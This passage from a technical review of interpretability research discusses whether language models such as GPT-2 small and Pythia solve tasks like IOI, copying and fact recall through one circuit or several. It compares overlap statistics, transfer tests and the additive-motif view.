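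A large count can therefore reflect very small differences between circuits. The XOR count has the same weakness, because a perfect circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two. Méloux and colleagues doubt that keeping only the smallest circuit would solve the problem, because they see no good reason to reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node. To tell variants from real alternatives, researchers have to measure how much the circuits overlap.

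### Searching away from known circuits

Chen and colleagues looked for real alternatives in GPT-2 small by making it costly for a search to reuse edges. They started from DiscoGP, the learned-mask method that replaces everything outside the circuit with zeros. DiscoGP gives each edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts this into a value between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. Once one run has produced a circuit $R$, the next run carries an extra penalty:

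$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the whole graph. The search adds this penalty to DiscoGP's three existing terms and minimises

$$F + \lambda_s S + \lambda_c C + \lambda_o\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R).$$

The fidelity term $F$ rewards right answers, the sparsity term $S$ rewards small circuits, and the completeness term $C$ rewards a leftover network that performs at chance. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between them. The sparsity term is the same kind of sum as the term weighted by $\lambda_o$, but taken over all edges, so a new edge adds a penalty of $\lambda_s\,\sigma(l_e)/|E|$, while an edge from $R$ adds $(\lambda_s+\lambda_o)\,\sigma(l_e)/|E|$. The search can still reuse an edge from $R$ if its benefit outweighs the larger penalty.

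On the "Mary and John" task (IOI), this method produced two standalone circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, all of which the full model also answered correctly. The circuits shared only 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges (4.1%). When Chen and colleagues removed A from the full model, its accuracy fell to 46.2%, and when they removed B, it fell to 45.8%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%.

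They found similar pairs for Python documentation and for sentences that test grammar, taken from a collection called BLiMP. In each case, they compared the scores of one right and one wrong continuation. They also ran the search 20 times per task and counted the edges that appeared in all 20 circuits.

| Task | Right / wrong continuation | Accuracy of the pair | Overlap of the pair | Edges in all 20 circuits |
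|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | the receiver's name / the giver's | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 11 |
| BLiMP grammar set | varies | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 37 |
| Pronoun gender | herself / himself | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 15 |
| Pronoun number | herself / themselves | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 10 |
| Noun number | eyes / eye | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 17 |
| Irregular nouns | hypothesis / hypotheses | 100%, 99.0% | 6.2% | 9 |
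| Noun after adjective | senator / senators | 98.5%, 97.0% | 7.5% | 22 |
| Irregular noun after adjective | child / children | 100%, 99.0% | 6.4% | 25 |
| Docstring | next argument / another argument | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 18 |

The overlaps are low for edges but higher for nodes. A and B overlap by 64.2% in nodes, because each uses around 70% of them. Two random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ mainly in how information travels between components, and much less in which components they use.

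Even so, A and B don't produce the answer independently. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, but the network then performs no better than chance. Either B depends on some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or the rest of the network stops B from working. The pair therefore doesn't show that the prediction is overdetermined.

### How much overlap chance would produce

For IOI, the overlap between A and B is small, at 96 edges, but it is twice what chance predicts, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlaps as close to chance. Two random sets of $a$ and $b$ edges from a graph of $N$ edges share $ab/N$ on average. For A and B that is $1158\times1289/32491\approx46$ edges, an overlap of 1.9%, and the actual figure is more than seven standard deviations higher. This comparison slightly overstates the evidence against the view that the circuits are different, because a working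 circuit has to connect the input to the output and a random set doesn't.

The 4.1% also appears to be the lowest overlap they found for IOI, not a typical one. In their series of 20 IOI circuits, also found with the penalty, the first two have 918 and 949 edges and share 213, an overlap of 12.9%, compared with 1.5% expected by chance. Without the penalty, pairs of runs that differed only in their random starting point overlapped by 18.5% on IOI and by up to 26.4% on the other tasks. The researchers warn that it is easy to mistake an overlap of about 20% for a stable algorithm. But that overlap is more than ten times the chance level, so it still shows some agreement between the circuits.

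The evidence for shared structure is stronger when more circuits are compared. Twenty random sets of 928.5 edges, the average size in this series, would almost certainly have no edge in common (the expected number is around $10^{-27}$). The 20 circuits in this series share 11 edges, and those in the series without the penalty share 20. Random sets would also use about 14,300 different edges in total, whereas the circuits in this series use 7,382, which means many edges recur.

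Chen and colleagues instead emphasise that the set of edges common to all the circuits shrinks as the number of circuits grows, from 213 edges with two circuits to 41 with five and 25 with ten. This doesn't look like convergence on a large shared mechanism. But the set reaches 11 edges with the sixteenth circuit and stays at that size through the twentieth.

The researchers repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, another small model, and again found low overlap, but with weaker circuits. The IOI circuits had an average of 2,215 edges and an accuracy of 79.6%, and all 20 shared 39 edges. Low overlap is therefore not unique to GPT-2 small, although that model's perfect accuracy on IOI may be.

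### A possible common core

The edges that recur across circuits could be the real circuit, and the rest could be optional. Chen and colleagues tested this by intersecting their IOI circuits and keeping only edges on a complete path from input to output. With only 11 edges left, the intersection still had an accuracy above 90%. They then searched all its subsets and found one with three edges that scored 86.7% with everything else set to zero.

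The three edges form a single chain. The first runs from the input to the first feed-forward block, the second from that block's output to the value input of head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting both from 0), and the third from that head to the output. In Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, head 10.7 is one of two negative name movers, heads that lower the scores of the names they attend to, so it seems a strange choice for a circuit that has to find the right name.

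The wiring may explain this. In this circuit, the head's queries and keys receive only zeros, so it should spread its attention almost evenly across positions. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, so "Mary" would get 1/14 of the attention and the two occurrences of "John" would get 2/14. If full attention to a name lowers its logit by $s$, "Mary" drops by $s/14$ and "John" by $2s/14$. "Mary" ends up ahead by $s/14$, and any positive margin counts as correct. The circuit would fail whenever the head suppresses the right name more than twice as strongly as the repeated one for the same amount of attention, which could explain why it doesn't reach 100%.

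This account is an inference from the wiring, and Chen and colleagues do not propose it. If it is right, the circuit solves IOI by a method that the intact model doesn't use. The head would help the right answer, "Mary", in the standalone circuit, but in the full model, where its queries and keys work, it attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers her score.

The three edges do behave like a core within the standalone circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed them from the circuits found with the penalty, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they barred the search from using these edges, it found no circuit for the whole task with above 80% accuracy.

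They answer that this core exists only because IOI combines two tasks. In half the prompts, known as ABBA, the right name comes first, as in "Mary and John ... John gave". In the other half, known as BABA, it comes second, as in "John and Mary ... John gave". They searched for a circuit on each half separately, with all three edges prohibited, and found sparse circuits that they describe as highly functional. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, circuits found on one variant of a task often failed on another, which also supports the idea that prompts for one task can need different mechanisms.

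But splitting the task also makes it easier. In ABBA prompts the first name is always right, so a circuit could succeed by copying it, without detecting that the other name is repeated. In BABA prompts a circuit could always copy the second name. Either shortcut would fail on every prompt in the other half. Two circuits that avoid the core on separate halves therefore don't show that a circuit for the whole task can avoid it. It would help to test each circuit on the other half.

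Chen and colleagues also cut the three edges from the otherwise intact model. Cutting any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so no single edge is necessary. Cutting any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, and cutting all three gave 31.2%. These results are hard to explain. The edges form a single chain, so one cut already breaks it, yet almost all the damage comes from the second cut. Accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% that guessing would give, so the damaged model predicts the wrong name more often than the right one.

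So there is good evidence that the standalone IOI circuits depend on a common core, but not that GPT-2 small normally solves the task through that core. Some of the shared edges may also not be specific to IOI. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that even circuits for unrelated tasks share components, and the connection from the input to the first feed-forward block also ranked highly in Punzo and colleagues' animacy circuits.

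### Circuits that change with the search

Chen and colleagues found that methods with no repulsion penalty also give different circuits after changes that should not matter, such as changing the order in which ACDC tests the heads within a layer. These heads run in parallel, so no order is more natural than another, and ACDC follows their numbering. When the researchers shuffled that order and kept the threshold fixed, the resulting IOI circuits averaged 353 edges under resampling ablation, of which 174 appeared in every circuit. Under zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, of which only 302 appeared in every circuit.

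About half of a typical ACDC circuit was stable under resampling, but only about a seventh was stable under zeroing. The resampling result fits a stable centre with a variable edge at least as well as it fits many separate circuits. The zeroing result supports the many-circuits view more strongly, though the zeroing circuits were slightly less accurate, at 87.5% against 90.8% for resampling.

EAP, which uses gradients to rank edges, selected different edges when researchers changed the names in the prompts, although replacing "John" and "Mary" with "Alice" and "Bob", for example, shouldn't change how the model does the task. The circuits overlapped less as the researchers kept more edges. EAP's circuits also performed relatively poorly on IOI, so some of this variation may come from poor estimates. Different edges don't always mean different mechanisms either, and Bayat Makou and colleagues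 treat differing circuits as equivalent versions of one circuit.

### The theorem

Chen and colleagues argue that such alternatives are to be expected in a large network. Their theorem concerns the contribution of each edge $e$ to the logits on a prompt $x$, which they write as $J_e(x)$. Take two sets of edges, $E_A$ and $E_B$, whose overlap is at most some small $\tau$. Suppose that their total contributions nearly match on every prompt in the task:

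$$\max_x\Big\lVert\sum_{e\in E_A}J_e(x)-\sum_{e\in E_B}J_e(x)\Big\rVert_\infty\le\delta .$$

This means that the two totals differ by at most $\delta$ for every logit on every prompt. By the theorem, both sets are then circuits that make the same predictions as the full model.

It relies on three assumptions:

- Removing an edge simply removes its term from the sum in the residual stream, and normalisation plays no part.
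- The effects of edges on the logits are approximately linear, so that one can add them up.
- The full model always prefers its answer by a margin of at least $\gamma$, and each pruned circuit's logits stay within $\delta$ of the full model's, where $\delta<\gamma/2$.

The last condition keeps the predicted token the same. The leading logit can fall by at most $\delta$ and a competing logit can rise by at most $\delta$, so the margin between them shrinks by at most $2\delta$, which is less than $\gamma$.

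The theorem assumes that two matching sets of edges exist. A separate argument about subset sums gives a reason to expect them. Suppose four edges contribute 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 to a margin. The first two add up to 1.4, and so do the last two, although the pairs share no edges. With more edges, the number of possible subsets grows much faster than the number of distinguishable totals, so such matches eventually become unavoidable.

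To make this precise, Chen and colleagues consider all subsets of $s$ edges out of $n$. If no edge contributes more than $B$ to any logit, every total lies between $-sB$ and $sB$. They round the totals to a grid with spacing $\delta$. If they track $D$ numbers (the number of prompts times the number of logits), the grid has at most

$$K=\left(\left\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil+1\right)^D$$

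cells. When there are more than $K$ subsets, at least two must fall in the same cell, and their totals then differ by at most $\delta$. To guarantee a pair with low overlap, some cell must also contain more subsets than could closely resemble any one of them.

This guarantee weakens quickly as prompts are added, because $K$ grows exponentially with $D$. The proof counts one edge for each head and feed-forward block, or 156 in GPT-2 small, and these have at most about $6\times10^{45}$ subsets of any one size. If each prompt supplied one number to match, rounded to ten possible values, 46 prompts would give $10^{46}$ cells, more than the number of subsets. The graph in the experiments is much finer and has about $10^{1937}$ subsets of 1,000 edges, so matches should be easier to find there. Real totals may also cluster in a few cells, and matches can exist even where the proof can't guarantee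 them.

A more serious gap is that the counting argument does not establish faithfulness to the full model. It produces two circuits that resemble each other, but both could be wrong in the same way. They resemble the full model only because the argument assumes that every pruned circuit stays within $\delta$ of the model's logits. The linear approximation is also doubtful for standalone circuits, because it describes small changes around the intact network, while a typical test of these circuits switches off 96% or more of the edges. The theorem gives a reason why alternative circuits might be common in networks with many small contributions, but the evidence that GPT-2 small has them comes from the experiments.

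### Matching two names or the whole output

The number of circuits the experiments find depends heavily on what a circuit has to reproduce. Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' learned-mask method, normally keeps the circuit's scores close to the full model's across the entire vocabulary. Chen and colleagues compared this with an objective that rewards only the right answer to the task. Apart from the objective, they varied only the random seed between runs, and they recorded the lowest overlap between any two circuits.

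| Task | What the circuit must match | Lowest overlap | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | whole output distribution | 0.340 | 498.5 | 96.95% |
| IOI | task answer only | 0.064 | 319.8 | 98.65% |
| Docstring | whole output distribution | 0.344 | 3,427.5 | 88.25% |
| Docstring | task answer only | 0.109 | 1,749.0 | 99.75% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the higher agreement is only apparent. They think matching the whole distribution forces the search to keep edges unrelated to the task, and that these edges make the circuits look alike. The circuits in the task-only rows are smaller and more accurate, which supports this explanation.

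A defender of the one-circuit view can argue from the same numbers that many subgraphs qualify because ranking two names correctly is a very weak requirement. As the requirement becomes stricter, fewer subgraphs qualify, and those that do are more alike. Even under the stricter objective, however, an overlap of 0.340 is far from a unique circuit, so the disagreement is smaller but unresolved.

The weaker requirement also doesn't ensure that a circuit produces the next token. In the IOI experiments, a circuit is correct if it scores "Mary" above "John", even if it scores "the" above both or shrinks a large margin between the names to almost nothing. The theorem, by contrast, requires the model's top choice among all tokens to stay the same. The standalone IOI circuits therefore show that GPT-2 small contains many subgraphs that can rank the two names correctly, but not that each would produce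 "Mary". If the explanation of head 10.7 is right, the three-edge circuit ranks "Mary" above "John" only because it lowers the score of "Mary" less, and words that never appeared in the prompt could easily outrank both names.

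## The view that different circuits are samples of one mechanism

Chen and colleagues treat each low-overlap circuit as another way for the model to do the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues agree that searches return different circuits, but argue that these can be samples from a class of interchangeable subgraphs that carry out the same computation.

Bayat Makou and colleagues base their explanation on redundancy. Suppose an early head can send the same information to a later head either directly or through a feed-forward block. ACDC tends to remove one of these routes and keep the other, and a slight change in the prompts can reverse the choice. Searches on two sets of prompts then return different edges, even though the model processed both sets in the same way. They call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

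### Changing the words but not the task

To look for this effect, they needed to vary the prompts while keeping the task fixed, so they used a copying task whose rule is the same whichever words appear. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the same five words again. It should predict the target, because the target followed those five words the first time.

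In four of the five conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band in the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models. The bands ranged from low to very high frequency, and within each one the most common words were about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. Each band had 703 lower-case words, with word lengths matched across bands. The fifth condition, the control, mixed the bands and drew common words more often. For each condition, the researchers generated three fresh sets of prompts and ran ACDC with resampling ablation on each set. They did this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

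The four larger models predicted the target at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest model did so only 30% of the time for the rarest words and 67% for the most common, so its results are less reliable. In the larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced the model's accuracy to 0.44% or less.

The circuits looked specialised. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was small in every model (0.013 to 0.032) but statistically distinguishable from zero. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger. Anyone who compared only the diagrams could conclude that Pythia copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

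### Swapping circuits between bands

In the four larger models, circuits found on one band transferred almost completely to the others, despite sharing as little as 37% of their edges. They averaged 88% to 96% accuracy on their own band and 86% to 95% on the rest. If each band used a different mechanism, a circuit found on one should do badly on the others.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions they appeared in. The edges common to all five, the "universal core", reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. But the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M parameters. The widely shared edges also include most of a known copying mechanism, built from previous-token and induction heads like those in the "Mary and John" circuit.

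In another test, the researchers started from the universal core, added edges specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. In Pythia-1.4B, the gain was 75.6 percentage points on the band the edges came from and 73.3 points on the others, a ratio of 97%. The lowest ratio in any model was 81%. They conclude that band-specific edges help with copying in general.

It is unclear which edges they added. They define band-specific edges as those selected in only one condition, and they report elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing. Yet in all five models, the own-band gain equals the entire gap between the universal core and the full circuit, to two decimal places. These results make more sense if they added every circuit edge outside the universal core. In that case, the test again measures how well whole circuits transfer and gives little information about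 edges unique to one band.

A small own-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained and was statistically significant in all five models. The researchers attribute it to resampling ablation, because it shrank to at most 1.2 points when they replaced ablated activations with zeros. But zero ablation also reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for any advantage to appear. Under mean ablation the advantage was not significant in any model, but in the three largest it was 4.8 to 6.9 points, more than under resampling. These results don't establish that the advantage is an artefact of resampling.

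Circuits from repeated runs on the same band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Even so, the circuits' average accuracy on prompts from another run was 99.0% to 101.7% of their accuracy on their own prompts. This is the strongest evidence for the sampling view, because the task and word frequency stayed the same between runs. One ACDC run is not enough to tell which edges the task needs and which another run would replace.

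### Swapping internal states

Because circuits are products of a search, Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the intact model. In an interchange intervention, they took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it at the same position and layer in a prompt from another band. If the two bands use the same internal format, the model should then predict the first prompt's target. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, and the success rate for swaps across bands was within 0.4 points of the rate for swaps within a band.

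The depth of the swap limits what this result can show. The researchers report it for the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and the third from last in Pythia-1.4B. By then, the residual stream may already contain the answer, and swapping it would transfer the answer regardless of how the model found it. The experiment shows that the bands represent a finished or nearly finished answer in the same way. Successful swaps at earlier layers and positions, where the model is still finding the target, would be better evidence of a shared mechanism.

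Predictions did stabilise later for rare words than for common ones. When the researchers converted the residual stream into token probabilities after every layer, they found that the prediction stabilised 78% to 90% of the way through the network for rare words and 61% to 72% for common ones. They found the same delay in the extracted circuits and the full models, and could not explain it.

### A second task

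They repeated the circuit comparisons on subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are". A noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They extracted another 75 circuits and compared three frequency bands with matched word lengths. Edges outside the shared core again helped other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own. Edges selected in at least three conditions recovered, on average, 99.6% to 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy.

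Some of the earlier patterns did not recur. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated runs. Only Pythia-410M showed a statistically significant own-band advantage, of 1.9 points. The researchers did not repeat the interchange interventions, so this task provides evidence only about circuits.

### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

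These comparisons depend on testing exactly the edges that the search selected, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call edge-level evaluation. The looser practice, which they call source-level evaluation, also restores a selected component's other outgoing edges. In Pythia-1.4B, a component has about 200 outgoing edges on average, so selecting one edge can restore hundreds of others.

For the universal core of Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 85 points higher at source level. The core is deliberately incomplete, so the missing connections had to come from edges that the search had rejected. In Pythia-70M, the difference between the two levels was 22 points.

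Source-level evaluation also makes a transfer test too easy to pass. Two circuits with different edges but the same sending components become identical networks, because the test restores all the edges that distinguished them. A researcher could then find perfect transfer only because the test compared a network with itself.

### A control with two known mechanisms

Perfect transfer would also mean little if the method couldn't detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. Under one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer from a table memorised in training. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could therefore have different answers.

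Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but preserved the memorised answers, and disabling the feed-forward blocks in those layers did the reverse. The researchers had therefore confirmed, without using ACDC, that these six models had two separate mechanisms.

The same search and tests gave very different results from those on word frequency. Circuits for one rule overlapped by 0.789 across repeated runs, but circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.211. When the researchers ran a circuit on the rule it wasn't extracted from, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 57.7%. Guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

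The control shows that the tests can detect two mechanisms when they use largely separate components. Alternative mechanisms that arise naturally in a trained language model may be much less distinct. On the copying task, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The test could miss a mechanism that made a smaller difference or affected only a few prompts.

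### When one task label hides several mechanisms

In a copying task, the rule stays the same by design. Most tasks are less uniform, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* gives evidence that prompts with the same task label can need different mechanisms. It also shows how an ordinary circuit search can hide these differences.

The experiment began with two plainly different tasks, addition and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which box and asks what one of the boxes contains. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition prompts had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. A circuit found on entity binding had a faithfulness of 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The researchers then ran one search on an equal mixture of the two tasks. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70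 on entity binding, at least as high as each specialised circuit on its own task. Of its edges, 28% occurred in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. One could not tell from its high faithfulness that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

They next ran 136 comparisons between variants of the same task in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The variants included IOI with two or three people, and entity binding with the queried object in different places in the list. Every circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. A circuit from one variant failed to transfer to another if it fell short of the second variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

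| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of these tasks, sequence completion is the most similar to the copying task in the Pythia study, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. The two papers' results therefore agree on their most similar tasks. Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

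The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers can plausibly add two, but a circuit for adding two may lack a step needed for three. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in Pythia-1.4B, where rare-word circuits scored 92.1% on common words but common-word circuits scored only 71.7% on rare ones. They attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Size can't explain the one-way transfers in the other study, because all the circuits for a given model were the same size. However, the 5% limit could have excluded weaker edges that another variant needed.

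To separate possible mechanisms, the researchers grouped the prompts before searching for circuits. They estimated how much each edge contributed on each prompt, recorded which edges accounted for 99% of the total, and clustered prompts with similar records. They then searched for one circuit per group. In mixtures of different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, 87% to 100% of prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants.

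For pairs with one-way or two-way transfer, however, the groups did not consistently show clearer structure than random splits of the prompts. The researchers treat each group as a hypothesis about a shared mechanism, which is sensible because the clustering will divide the prompts even if the model handles them all the same way.

### A separate circuit for every prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoided averaging over prompts by using ACC++, a method that traces a circuit from a single run of the model. It starts with the heads that directly affect the answer and works backward to find what makes each one attend where it does. For each head, it splits each earlier component's output into signals that each lie along one direction the head can read. In a calculation based on the recorded activations, it removes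 the most influential signals until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the process for any earlier heads it reaches.

They applied this to IOI prompts with both name orders and 15 different wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clearly separate groups by name order, the same ABBA and BABA split that Chen and colleagues used. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups by wording instead.

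The two groups in GPT-2 small shared many signals, but an important name mover, head 9.9, received very different signals in each. When a prompt mentioned Jack and then Kelly, and Kelly was the right answer, four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 used this to identify the name. When the right name came first, head 9.9 relied on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure. A diagram with one node per head would show head 9.9 moving the right name in both cases, but would not show this difference.

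Franco and colleagues used language models to describe the signals, and they call these descriptions suggestive. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that passed a statistical test. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues also did not test whether a circuit from one group works on prompts from another. The groups are based on comparisons of structure, and that kind of evidence proved misleading for word frequency. The grouping by wording in Pythia-160M especially needs such a test, because that model's copying circuits also differed across frequency bands without any large difference in function.

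### The limits of swapping

Three of these comparisons show why researchers need to swap circuits as well as measure their overlap.

| Comparison | Overlap | Result of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Copying in Pythia-1.4B, different frequency bands | 0.37 | 86% accuracy on other bands, 88% on own |
| Copying and memorised answers in small models | 0.21 | 58% accuracy on the other rule, 99.9% on own |
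| Entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, first and eighth object | 0.41 | First-object circuit has faithfulness 0.27 on the eighth, 0.93 on the first |

The frequency circuits overlapped less than the entity-binding circuits but transferred much better. The models and search methods differ, so the overlaps aren't strictly comparable, but low overlap is clearly not enough evidence of a second mechanism. A more useful test compares swapping circuits across conditions with swapping them across repeated runs of the same condition. If both swaps preserve the behaviour, the different edges give no reason to infer different computations. If only the swaps across repeated runs preserve it, the conditions probably differ in a way that matters, especially when swapping internal states also fails.

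A swap can succeed even if the bands use the same edge at different token positions, because ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all positions together. When Bayat Makou and colleagues estimated the importance of shared edges position by position, the bands differed slightly more than repeated runs did.

These swaps also cannot detect differences inside a component. An edge from one head to another carries every signal in the first head's output. Circuits for the two name orders in GPT-2 small could therefore transfer perfectly even if head 9.9 used different signals in each. Bayat Makou and colleagues explicitly exclude both kinds of difference from their claim.

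Swapping circuits between conditions also cannot count mechanisms that operate in all of them. If Pythia copied every word by two parallel routes, each circuit could contain parts of both, as the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding did, and would work equally well on rare and common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with several independent pathways in the model, and propose ablating multiple circuits to test this. Their experiments support "one mechanism" in the sense that the model processes rare and common words the same way, but that process could involve several mechanisms at once.

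## The view that several mechanisms add up to one answer

On the additive view, several mechanisms run at once and each supplies only part of the answer's logit, whereas each of Chen and colleagues' circuits can do the whole task alone. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, call this pattern of partial contributions the additive motif. They speculate that models generally tend toward it because combining several shallow circuits takes fewer sequential steps than building one deep circuit.

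They illustrate the idea with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6 by combining two circuits, neither of which tests for that on its own. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, the other adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant of 1.5 favours "false". "True" wins by 0.5 for 12, where both circuits contribute, and "false" wins by 0.5 for 8 and 9, where only one does.

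Chughtai and colleagues set three conditions for calling a computation additive. Several components must each raise the logit of the right answer, their effects on other tokens must differ in kind, and the right answer must benefit from the combination. The second condition excludes duplicates, so heads A and B in the "Mary and John" toy case, which both copy the same name, would not count as two additive mechanisms.

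### Recalling a capital city

Chughtai and colleagues tested this view on Pythia-2.8B with 106 prompts such as "Fact: England has the capital city of". Each prompt contains a subject (England) and a relation (has the capital city of). They kept only facts for which the model ranked the right answer in its top ten, and the model usually ranked that answer first.

"Summing Up the Facts" splits each head's direct contribution to the right answer by the tokens it came from. A subject head gets on average more than ten times as much from the subject's tokens as from the relation's, and a relation head the reverse. The remaining heads are mixed. Subject heads raise the scores of facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them, so they boost "basketball" even in "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads boost many answers of the right type, such as city names, mostly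 regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The feed-forward blocks at the last position also boost many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward blocks 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the logit. In the example below, the "London" column follows those shares, and the other numbers are invented.

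| Mechanism | "London" | "Paris" | "English" | "city" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 1.8 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Relation heads | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Mixed heads | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Total | 9.9 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 8.2 |

The subject heads alone would predict "English", and the relation heads alone would predict "city". Together they give "London" 4.2 and "city" 3.2, because only "London" gets a large contribution from both. The mixed heads alone would also predict "London", since they already combine the two sources. A sum can contain smaller sets of heads that are each enough to produce the answer, so the additive view doesn't exclude alternative circuits.

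The real model's outputs contain traces of both sources. On the England prompt, the most important relation head ranked "city" first and "London" eighth. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model's first choice was "Italy", followed by "Albania", a wrong country, and "Rome", the city where the Colosseum stands.

Chughtai and colleagues then removed each group's direct contribution in turn. They left its effects on later components in place, because removing a component entirely can cause others to compensate. The table gives their results for the capital-city prompts. The last column converts the loss (the average negative logarithm of the right answer's probability) back into a typical probability.

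| Direct contribution removed | Loss | Typical probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 24% |
| Subject heads | 2.36 | 9% |
| Mixed heads | 2.69 | 7% |
| Relation heads | 4.32 | 1.3% |
| Feed-forward blocks | 4.55 | 1.1% |

Every group matters to the model's confidence. But a lower probability doesn't necessarily change the prediction, so these figures don't show that all four groups are needed to keep the right answer in first place.

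By the same reasoning, the circuit for the "Mary and John" task is incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the model must also work out that the next word should be a name. Wang and colleagues measured only the margin between the two names, so their circuit leaves this part out.

### One mechanism or two

Two paths in a diagram can be one mechanism drawn twice. One check is to intervene on the first path and see whether the second behaves the same. This isn't enough by itself, because exact duplicates would pass. Another check is to look for inputs on which one path fails and the other still works.

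The two-rule networks that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained nearly pass both checks. But they switch between mechanisms depending on a cue, whereas the additive view requires mechanisms that contribute to the same answer.

The subject and relation paths do well on both checks. Chughtai and colleagues copied the outputs of the five most important relation heads from a prompt about one athlete into a prompt about another. Performance did not fall on average, so those heads apparently carried little information about the athlete. When they ran the same experiment with countries, the margin fell slightly.

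An unfamiliar name can make only the subject path fail. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The model apparently had no information about Batkin, but the rest of the prompt was enough to make it name a sport.

Individual subject heads are harder to separate. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. They ranked the heads by direct effect on the answer and found that the second to sixth, starting with head 21.9, got much of their effect from the output of head 16.20 (head 20 in layer 16). Chughtai and colleagues list both as separate subject heads for sport, but counting them as two mechanisms would count some of the same information twice.

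The team also replaced the later part of the computation with a simple classifier built from head 16.20's weights. It chose the right sport for 98% of the athletes, but it only had to choose among baseball, basketball and American football. This restriction can make one head look almost sufficient, because no mechanism is needed to establish that the answer is a sport.

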